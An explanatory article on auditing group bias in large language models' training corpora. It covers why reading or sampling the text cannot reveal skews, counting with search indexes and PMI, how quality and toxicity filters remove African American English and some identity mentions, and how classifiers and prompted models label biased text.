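# Finding group bias in language models trained on more text than anyone can read

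## Why reading the data does not reveal the bias

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, called its corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many tools that sort job applications, summarise medical notes or answer customers. Most of the text comes from the public web and reflects the habits of the people who wrote it, including which names appear beside which jobs, whose dialect gets into print, and who appears in news stories as a suspect or a witness. A model can pick up these habits and treat people differently by sex, race, religion, age or way of speaking. An audit for group bias is an attempt to establish whether a given model (the target model) does so, for which groups, in which direction and by how much.

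An auditor cannot find group bias in a modern language model by reading its training corpus. There is too much text to read, and the auditor is usually looking for a proportion, which no single document can show. The second problem would remain even if the corpus were far smaller.

### What counts as bias

Researchers use the word "bias" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, a model is biased if it treats two groups differently on average when everything else is equal. The size of that difference is the group gap. If a model recommends an interview for 61% of applications under one set of names and 58% of the same applications under another, the group gap is 3 percentage points. A group gap is not necessarily a problem. For example, a model should bring up cervical screening more often with women than with men.

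In the normative sense, bias is an unfair difference, and calling a difference unfair requires a standard from outside the data, such as a law or a professional rule. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, where they define social biases in text as "hateful, toxic, or stereotypical content targeting demographic identities". Counting can settle the descriptive question of whether a difference exists but not the normative question of whether it is unfair, although it usually supplies the facts that people then argue over.

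The harms also differ. One is stereotyped portrayal, as when a model makes nearly all the nurses in its stories women or gives its criminals names from one ethnic group. This affects how readers see everyone in the group, including people who never use the model. Another is unequal decisions, which affect particular people. For example, the model responds differently to the same application, loan request or list of symptoms because of a name. A third is worse service, where the model works less well for some users. It may misread a question in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and answer a different question.

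A model can show one kind of group bias without the others, and the different kinds need not leave the same traces in a corpus. Stereotyped portrayal comes from sentences that someone could in principle read. Worse service for a group may instead come from missing text, which nobody can find by reading the corpus.

### How developers assemble a corpus

A model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model works through the corpus in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts its internal settings to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. It ends up with something like a vast table of what tends to follow what, so a lopsided pattern spread over a million harmless documents can affect the model even though no single document would. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an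 assistant. Developers show it sample conversations, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reward it for success at tasks that a program can score. Bias can enter at either stage, but pre-training uses far more text.

Few developers fully describe the text they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the training data, the code and the intermediate versions of the models, so outsiders can follow the whole process.

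They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not identify as English. About 39 billion documents, or 15%, remained.

Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up two out of every three remaining documents, and left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header, left 9.8 billion. A third pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, keeping at least one copy of each, and cut another 14% of the text.

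In the last step, mixing, the team decided how much of each kind of text to train the model on. Classifiers sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team then trained many very small models on different blends, measured how each did on a set of test tasks, and used the results to predict the best blend for the large model. That blend was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team dropped the documents with the lowest quality scores and repeated those with the highest, up to seven times. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

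People wrote the rules for selecting the training text and checked examples along the way, but programs made the billions of individual decisions. A filter may keep more of one group's writing than of another's. The selection also changes how often text appears. A sentence that was on ten thousand web pages may be kept only once, while a page that a classifier rated highly may appear seven times. An auditor who reads the raw crawl is therefore reading a different collection from the one the model was trained on.

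Other developers filter their data differently. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens from web pages, code, PDFs and text written by other models, and explains that the developers trained two language models to filter the web pages. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model, cleaned most of their 2.8 trillion tokens with fixed rules because they did not want a filtering model to introduce its own biases. Some teams do almost no filtering themselves. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed so that outsiders can audit it, the developers combined ready-made corpora of about 450 billion tokens and relied on the cleaning that earlier teams had done. One team's judgement about what counts as good text can therefore affect models that the team never worked on.

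### How long the reading would take

A person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would read 30 million words a year. Reading one trillion words would take about 33,000 such people one year.

Developers measure training text in tokens. Four tokens of English are roughly three words, so a trillion tokens would take about 25,000 person-years to read. In an online list of training datasets, Lockwood gives 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen-3-max, 120 times as many. The reading times below are rough because some of these datasets contain much code or Chinese.

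| Model | Training text, in tokens | Reading time, in person-years | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 7,500 | Lockwood |
| OPEN-1B | 0.45 trillion | 11,000 | *OPEN-1B* |
| Index-1.9B | 2.8 trillion | 70,000 | *Index SLM Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 150,000 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 trillion | 520,000 | *JoyAI-LLM Flash* |
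| Qwen-3-max | 36 trillion | 900,000 | Lockwood |

Even the most carefully chosen training text is too much for anyone to read. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens picked to improve its mathematics, coding and question answering. This small addition would take 2,500 person-years to read. Other language models generated much of it, so a reader who found something odd would have to work out where those models got it.

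### Why a sample does not rescue the reader

A random sample can reveal the common features of a corpus too large to read, just as a poll can predict a national vote without questioning every voter. Sampling fails for rare features, and writing by or about minority groups is often very rare.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Data Caricatures* that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in general-purpose corpora. A random sample of 10,000 documents would then contain, on average, 0.7 examples at the low estimate and 18 at the high one. At the low estimate, about half of such samples would contain no examples.

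Reading a random sample of 10,000 documents would take one person about 470 hours, nearly three months of full-time work, and yield 18 examples of the dialect at best. This estimate uses the average document length in the pool of cleaned text from which the Olmo 3 team drew their mix, about 930 tokens, or 700 words. Eighteen examples are enough to establish that the dialect is present, but too few to describe how it is used. If nine of them turned out to be song lyrics, the true share of lyrics could lie anywhere between about a quarter and three-quarters. Collecting a thousand examples by random sampling would mean reading between 560,000 and 14 million documents, which would take between 13 and more than 300 person-years.

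An auditor can use a program to search for the relevant documents instead of waiting to come across them, but will not see any that the program misses.

### Why a skew is invisible in any one document

Suppose men and women appear equally often in a corpus, but 52% of the people described in it as brilliant are men. Each sentence is unobjectionable on its own, since somebody praised a colleague who may well have deserved it. A reader could go through all of these sentences without noticing anything wrong, because the skew exists only in the total.

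How many such sentences must a reader find before a 52/48 split can be told from an even one? The usual calculation accepts a 5% risk of announcing a skew that is not there, and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real one. The normal curve turns those two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of mentions needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / (0.52 − 0.50)]² ≈ 4,900.

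If one document in 100,000 contains a relevant mention, finding 4,900 mentions means reading 490 million documents. At 700 words each, that would take about 11,000 person-years for one adjective and one pair of groups. The sample size formula divides by the square of the distance from an even split, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the reading.

| Split in the corpus | Relevant mentions needed | Documents to read | Person-years |
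|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 190 | 19 million | 450 |
| 55/45 | 780 | 78 million | 1,800 |
| 52/48 | 4,900 | 490 million | 11,000 |
| 51/49 | 19,600 | 2 billion | 46,000 |

A reader who stops early might report a bias in the wrong direction. If the true split were 52/48 in favour of men, a reader who stopped after 100 relevant mentions would find women ahead about three times in ten.

The calculation also underestimates how much someone would have to read. It treats every mention as independent evidence, but web text is full of copies. The OPEN-1B developers, for example, knew that two of their sources overlapped and left the near-duplicates in. The calculation also assumes that the reader classifies every mention correctly. If the reader misclassifies one in ten at random, the visible split shrinks to 51.6/48.4, and the number of mentions needed rises from 4,900 to about 7,700.

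### Corpora that outsiders cannot see

All of this supposes that the reader has the text. For the most widely used models, nobody outside the company does.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on five criteria about the data behind their main model: its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could rebuild it. The average score was 15%. Eight companies met none of the criteria. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer gave the size, and only IBM met all five criteria. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright suits against developers discourage openness, which is plausible, though IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to.

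Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. Two of them belong to the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, whose online register, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it.

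The register also grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Two small European developers, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, earned an A or better for transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got transparency grades in the C range, and most of their summaries got a D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both.

Even a perfect summary of a model's training data would do little to help an audit of bias. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists non-discrimination among its aims, because companies building on a model could use the summary to judge how diverse its data are. But developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they must describe the demographic make-up of the data only where that information is "readily available". For the size of the text, they tick one of three boxes,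 the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared eleven summaries and found six in that top box. These include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop.

Developers who publish a model may still disclose little about its data. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then released the weights, the numbers needed to run it. Willison, in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation. Researchers who want to study a corpus directly are therefore largely limited to open ones such as Olmo 3's, and they can extend their findings to the big commercial models only by assuming that those models' data are similar. That is a reasonable guess, since all developers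 draw on the same web, but they may filter and mix the data very differently.

### What human readers can and cannot do

Manual review can also expose annotators to psychologically harmful material, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, and an audit for bias sends them to pages that most people would close.

Careful readers also disagree about whether a text is harmful. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to judge texts from a web corpus. The three agreed well on whether a text showed features of the dialect, and fairly well on whether a native speaker had written it. They agreed no more often than chance on whether the text gave a stereotyped or harmful picture of the dialect's speakers, with a kappa of −0.021 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On whether a language model ought to produce such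 text, kappa was 0.188. An audit by reading would need agreement most on these last two questions. Hiring more readers would not obviously help. If the disagreement comes from different experiences and values, as Deas and colleagues think, an average over more people would mostly reflect which people were asked.

Readers also tend to notice the biases they are looking for and miss others. Majumdar and colleagues sort biased text by nine characteristics, including gender, race, religion and disability, and about 12% of the biased texts in their collection target more than one. The nine characteristics form 36 pairs, plus larger combinations. A reader using this list would probably catch an insult to a religion and might catch one aimed at women of that religion. The same reader could miss a pattern concerning regional accents, which are not on the list, however often it recurred.

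The Index-1.9B team found a harmless example of this problem in Common Crawl, where one drop-down menu listing the months of the year appeared 156,000 times. Someone reading a single page would have seen an ordinary menu, and only software that compared exact strings of characters across the crawl could identify the repetition. A skewed way of writing about a group is just as hard to notice by reading, and it is harder to detect with software because the wording changes from page to page and exact matching misses it.

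Research on web corpora began with people looking at modest amounts of text. Majumdar and colleagues cite three early audits. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched a subsample of Common Crawl for sexual and hateful content. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a cleaned web corpus, and linked the sentiment of its text about racial groups to biased answers from a question-answering model. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) had people assess a small portion of web-crawled text in many languages for quality and offensive content. Only Kreutzer and colleagues relied chiefly on human judgement of the text. Luccioni and Viviano already relied on word-sequence counts and simple classifiers, so researchers had begun to move from reading to measuring when corpora were much smaller than they are now.

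Reading a small sample is still useful for finding common faults. If 1% of documents have some fault, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Reading also helps people write the rules that programs then apply. To help Ettinger and colleagues keep private papers out of Olmo 3's academic PDFs, human annotators first worked out which kinds of documents nobody had meant to publish, and language models then applied that scheme to more than 150 million files. Reading is also the best check on automatic labels. When people read texts that a classifier had labeled African American English for Deas and colleagues, many turned out to be lists of search terms and musicians' names. By reading a few hundred documents from a program's output, an auditor can judge how far to trust its count across billions of documents.

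## Counting who and what is in the corpus

A program can count things across a whole corpus, even one too large for anyone to read. Counting takes fewer resources than any other step in an audit, and it avoids the main weakness of sampling, which is that a sample can miss words that occur only a handful of times. It suits narrow questions, such as how often "nurse" appears near "she", or what share of the pages in a dialect a filter removed.

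### How an index makes trillions of tokens searchable

Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would be slow. An index is a rearrangement of the corpus, made once, that speeds up every later search. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built one for 5 trillion tokens with a structure called a suffix array. For the six-word text "the nurse said the nurse left", the program takes the stretch from each word to the end of the text and sorts the six stretches alphabetically.

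| Row | Text from this word to the end | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 6 |
| 2 | nurse left | 5 |
| 3 | nurse said the nurse left | 2 |
| 4 | said the nurse left | 3 |
| 5 | the nurse left | 4 |
| 6 | the nurse said the nurse left | 1 |

The index stores only the last column, since the program can look up the rest in the text. All occurrences of a phrase now sit in neighbouring rows. "The nurse" fills rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find the first and last matching rows, the program keeps halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Searching a trillion rows takes about 40 halvings. Infini-gram counts a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens.

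Later tools have reduced the storage or time this takes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index from genetics that takes up 44% as much space as the text, while earlier systems needed 2 to 29 times the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, and can count a short phrase in less than half a second. *Cascade* (2026) describes a way to build suffix arrays on graphics processors. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) adds "soft" search, which also finds phrases similar to the query, and its exact lookups are about 33 times faster than Infini-gram's. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word, so an auditor who finds a stereotyped sentence in a model's output can check whether the model copied it.

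A count of exact matches is a minimum. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses Infini-gram to count copies of sentences from books, explains that the search misses copies that differ only in the style of a quotation mark or the position of a line break. A count of zero needs checking, because an index that is down or a badly formed query also returns nothing. The index may also leave out part of the training data. For the OLMo 2 models, it covers the main corpus but not the separate mix of text that the developers used at the end of training.

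### What the counts show

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) combined a search index with a program that goes through every document and keeps counts. They used these tools to run sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including analyses of document length, duplicates, source websites, toxic language and the sentiment of sentences that mention different groups. On C4, which has about 150 billion tokens, the full set took 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost about $443.

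For the sentiment analysis, a program scored each sentence containing a word for a gender, religion or race on a scale from negative to positive, then averaged the scores. Most groups scored neutral or slightly positive. Terms with "black" scored more negatively than the others in every corpus tested. The size of these scores depends heavily on the method. The developers of the Pile, one of these corpora, had earlier found slightly negative scores for most groups. Elazar and colleagues think this is probably because the developers scored only the words that appeared most often near each term. An auditor can therefore compare groups scored in the same way, but not scores from different studies.

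Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, made a similar comparison in C4 by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model trained on C4 showed a bias in the same direction. The gap between the two percentages was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, but it was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a single figure for a corpus can average over sources that differ considerably.

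Counting every document matters most for small groups. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) uses web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open web corpora with 30.9 billion documents between them. An early version sampled about a fiftieth of the English text, and whole regions, including the Caribbean, seemed to be missing. The gaps disappeared when the researchers counted every document.

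### Measuring association

Raw counts can mislead when one word is simply more common than another. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of text windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A window is a stretch of a chosen length, such as ten words or a paragraph. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Each increase of 1 doubles how often they appear together relative to chance, and each decrease of 1 halves it.

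Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 windows, "nurse" appears in 10,000 of them (1%), and "she" appears in 50,000. If the two words were unrelated, 1% of the "she" windows, or 500, would also contain "nurse", but the program finds 1,500.

| Pair | Windows with the pronoun | Expected with "nurse" | Found with "nurse" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 50,000 | 500 | 1,500 | log₂(3) = 1.58 |
| nurse, he | 80,000 | 800 | 400 | log₂(0.5) = −1 |

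The two scores differ by 2.58, so "nurse" is six times as likely to appear in a "she" window as in a "he" window. The raw counts, 1,500 and 400, differ by less than a factor of four because "he" is the more common word.

These scores do not show that the text is unfair or even inaccurate, because an accurate corpus from a country where most nurses are women would produce a similar pattern. To tell whether the text exaggerates, an auditor must compare it with an outside figure, such as employment statistics. When "she" and "nurse" appear in the same window, "she" may also refer to the patient rather than the nurse.

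PMI is also unreliable for rare words. Suppose a surname appears in only 10 windows, one of which contains "nurse". We would expect 0.1 such windows by chance, so the score is log₂(10), or 3.32. That is more than twice the score for "she", and it comes from a single sentence. Surnames from small minorities are the most likely to produce such scores, so an auditor should set a minimum count before comparing scores.

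### African American English in twelve corpora

A dialect is harder to count than a word, because no single word identifies it. Deas and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be African American English, White-aligned English, Hispanic-aligned English or something else. They counted a document as African American English if that was the most likely label. They searched eight corpora in full and a large sample of each of the other four.

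| Corpus | Share labelled African American English | About one document in |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 110,000 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| OpenWebText, Dolmino-mix, FineWeb | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| The Pile | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| RefinedWeb, Dolma | 0.12% | 830 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 560 |

Even these shares are probably too high. The study's three annotators judged 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out of C4, and most had no identifiable features of the dialect. Oddly, the classifier was less accurate when it was more confident. The annotators found features in 45% of texts it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. If roughly four in ten of all the labelled documents were really in the dialect, C4's share would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%,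 not counting any texts the classifier missed.

Much of the dialect in the corpus is not everyday speech. About 12% of the labelled documents in C4 share a run of eight tokens with known hip-hop lyrics. Among C4 texts with features of the dialect, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some looked machine-generated, and others came from companies' social media accounts or from forum users exaggerating the dialect, so a model trained on this material learns the dialect partly from imitations.

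The annotators also judged 28.9% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, and said 24.5% portrayed speakers in a stereotyped or harmful way. They hardly agreed with one another on either question, so these percentages are a rough summary of three people's opinions.

### How filters change who is represented

C4 is the best-known case of a filter that removed one group's writing. Its developers dropped every page that contained any word from a list first written to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step, using the same tweet-trained classifier. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The 42% is approximate because the classifier often mistakes other text for African American English, but the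 gap is very wide.

Only about 31% of the removed documents fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues also calculated PMI between mentions of an identity and removal by the list, and found the strongest link for words about sexual orientation. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

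The list outlived C4. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, a later and larger corpus, came from C4.

Many developers now use classifiers to score pages for quality or educational value, and some developers keep very little of what they score. The experiments in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for instance, kept only the top 10% of the data in each language. Such filtering can shrink a dialect's share of the corpus. African American English makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the subset containing FineWeb's most educational pages, which is a thirtyfold drop. Part of the drop must come from subject matter, since educational pages contain little conversation in any dialect, but a model trained on FineWeb-Edu still gets a much smaller share of African American English.

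Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2 texts, half of which the classifier had confidently labelled African American English and half White mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the African American English texts, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. The 13 included the filters that identify a text's language and those that detect toxicity. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters whose developers had used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

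The dialect itself may not explain all of this, for two reasons. First, the test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the annotators found genuine dialect in fewer than a third of C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low-scoring texts were lists of search terms, which a quality filter ought to remove. Second, the African American English texts were about a third shorter on average, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier whose scores depended on length. Another test used material known to be in the dialect but had no mainstream English for comparison. In that test, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcribed conversation over tweets and song lyrics. The filters probably do penalise African American English, but the count of 13 out of 16 is weak evidence of how strongly.

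Filters also change which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of Common Crawl pages from August 2024, found the names of people with Wikipedia entries, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They ran seven filters and measured how many mentions each one removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The last column is calculated from their figures.

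| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| The C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
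| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that word lists and toxicity classifiers remove women more often than men. One reason is that, among Western women, these filters removed pornographic actors most. But they remove so little that women's share of mentions barely changes. The quality filters remove far more, and they raise women's share. Women make up about a fifth of mentions before filtering, so the imbalance in the original web pages is much larger than any change these filters make.

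*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the people who write web pages rather than the people written about, using 10.3 million websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves. The researchers ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites. One widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were full of product and place names that the detector treated as foreign words. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality. Removing the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a copy of GPT-3's quality filter eliminated a third of the pages by home inspectors.

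*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) claims that scraping and quality filtering tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western nations. The results in *AboutMe* partly support this. Most of the language detectors favoured pages from English-speaking countries, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. They had expected filters to prefer the polished pages of organisations, but pages by individuals passed the filters more often.

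### What counting misses

Many words have innocent uses. One of the lists that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested came from a database of hate speech, and its five most common matches included "married to" and "of white". Elazar and colleagues used a different list to look for toxic language, and it flagged 17% of documents in a corpus of academic papers, a higher share than in any of the web corpora. This may be because scholars who study prejudice have to use its vocabulary. To avoid counting black paint as a mention of Black people, Elazar and colleagues searched for racial terms only in combination with words such as "man" or "people". This is a sensible precaution, but the search misses mentions that use phrases they did not think of.

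Counts also don't show how a writer meant the words. "Women can't drive" adds one to the count whether the writer believes it, is mocking it or quotes it to object. Dodge and colleagues point out that a slur may cause less offence when a member of the group uses it, and that hateful text need not contain any listed word. Elazar and colleagues searched C4 for toxic documents after a word list had already been used to remove the obvious cases. Their own word list flagged 0.01% of documents, while their classifier flagged 5.75%. The classifier also makes mistakes, but finding an insult made of ordinary words requires a method that takes meaning into account.

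Writers seldom mention traits they expect readers to assume, such as that a surgeon is white or that a job applicant can walk. A search for "white surgeon" will therefore find few of the white surgeons in a corpus, and comparing that count with the count for "Black surgeon" would be badly misleading. Stranisci and Hardmeier's count has a related gap, because it covers people well known enough for a Wikipedia entry and leaves out everyone who appears only as "she" or "a Nigerian student".

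Authors' identities are even harder to count. Al Ghussin and colleagues could assign a region to only 25.6% of documents, and they caution that the label describes a web address, not the person who wrote the page. Lucy and colleagues got closer by using people's descriptions of themselves, but they did not try to measure race or gender, which people state less often on such pages and which a program could easily get wrong. That leaves auditors with indirect signs such as dialect, and these can be unreliable. Deas and colleagues examined texts in C4 that had features of African American English, and half did not appear to be written by native speakers.

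## Using models to read the corpus

A language model takes the surrounding words into account, so it can often distinguish a hostile sentence the writer means from one the writer is mocking, which a word count can't do. It also reads much faster than a person. An auditor can therefore use one model, the auditor model, to label another model's training text.

An auditor model usually labels one text at a time, so it cannot detect a skew across the corpus any better than a human reader can. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) treats hate speech and explicit stereotypes as measurable in a single text, but under-representation and implicit stereotypes as measurable only across a dataset. To measure those last two, an auditor has to combine labels from many texts.

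### Training a small classifier

Majumdar and colleagues tested small classifiers and large prompted models on the same 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets. The texts include stereotypes, hateful posts and sentences that pair a gender with a job. Labels show which of nine demographic axes, if any, a text targets: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. About 70% of the texts are biased.

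The researchers built each classifier from a small model that had already learned general English, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa. These models had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers added nine outputs, each giving the probability that a text targets one of the nine axes. They then fine-tuned the model by running the labelled training texts through it several times and adjusting the parameters after each batch to bring the nine probabilities closer to the labels. A finished classifier treats a text as unbiased if all nine probabilities are low.

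Few of the training texts concern physical appearance or age, so a classifier can score well on average while doing badly on both. In half of the runs, the researchers weighted errors on rare axes more heavily. This reduced the share of biased texts that DeBERTa-v2-XL missed from 7.5% to 4.7%, while its false positive rate rose only from 20.3% to 22.5%. The trade-off was much worse for GPT-2-XL, whose false positive rate rose from 25.3% to 42.6%.

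### Prompting a large model with a written policy

A large model can identify biased text without further training if the auditor writes down what counts as bias. The policy that Majumdar and colleagues used has an entry for each axis, with examples of biased text and of safe text, such as a sentence that criticises a stereotype. A program adds each text below the policy and prompts the model to list the codes of all the categories that apply. Another program extracts the codes from the answer, or marks the answer as invalid if it cannot interpret it.

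Auditors can change such a policy in minutes, whereas a small classifier needs new labelled examples. But the policy's wording greatly affects what the model flags. This policy gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of a gender stereotype, so a model that follows it closely would flag plain descriptions of women cooking.

Labelled examples in the prompt help a great deal if they resemble the text being labelled. For each new text, the researchers had a program find the five or ten most similar texts in the training set and add them to the prompt. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B named exactly the right set of axes for 5% of texts. That figure rose to 50% with ten similar examples but stayed at 5% with ten random ones.

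Görge and colleagues are more cautious about using a large model. They worry that its own biases would enter the results, so their pipeline gives it only narrow subtasks that people can check or that follow established sociolinguistic research.

### How many errors the models make

The table shows the results for prompted models with ten similar examples and for classifiers trained with extra weight on rare axes. F1 combines two shares, the share of flagged texts that are biased (precision) and the share of biased texts that the model flags (recall):

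F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better.

| Model | Type | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompted moderation model | 75.2 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 87.5 | 74.6% | 2.1% | 378 |
| GLM-4-9B | Prompted | 87.0 | 77.5% | 2.3% | 385 |
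| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Prompted | 87.4 | 55.2% | 7.5% | 630 |
| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuned | 92.0 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 93.0 | 32.5% | 3.3% | 36 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 |
| GPT-2-XL | Fine-tuned | 91.2 | 42.6% | 3.8% | 82 |

The F1 scores make the prompted models look better than they are. The error rates imply that about 74% of the texts used for scoring were biased, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 85. Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B come close to this, flagging three-quarters of the harmless texts. Without examples in the prompt, all the prompted models scored below 85.

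The fine-tuned classifiers did better, but they had the advantage of being trained on texts from the same twelve datasets as the test texts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but some of these datasets consist of sentences built from templates, and a classifier can learn the template. DeBERTa-v2-XL got a perfect score on BEC-Pro, a templated set about gender and jobs. It scored 85 on RedditBias, which consists of real comments, and 77 on StereoSet. Web text contains few such templates, so the lower scores are a better guide to how the classifier would do on a corpus.

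The prompted models all date from 2024, and the researchers did not let them reason before answering. Current models are far more capable, and one that reasons first would probably make fewer errors, though reasoning takes extra time on every text.

Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, can also detect open hatred in a corpus, with an F1 of 90 on the hateful posts in HateXplain. But it fails on stereotypes. A sentence that assumes every nurse is a woman, for example, contains nothing that a moderator would normally remove. The model's F1 was 36 on StereoSet, 17 on BBQ, a set of short scenes about people from different groups, and 0 on BEC-Pro.

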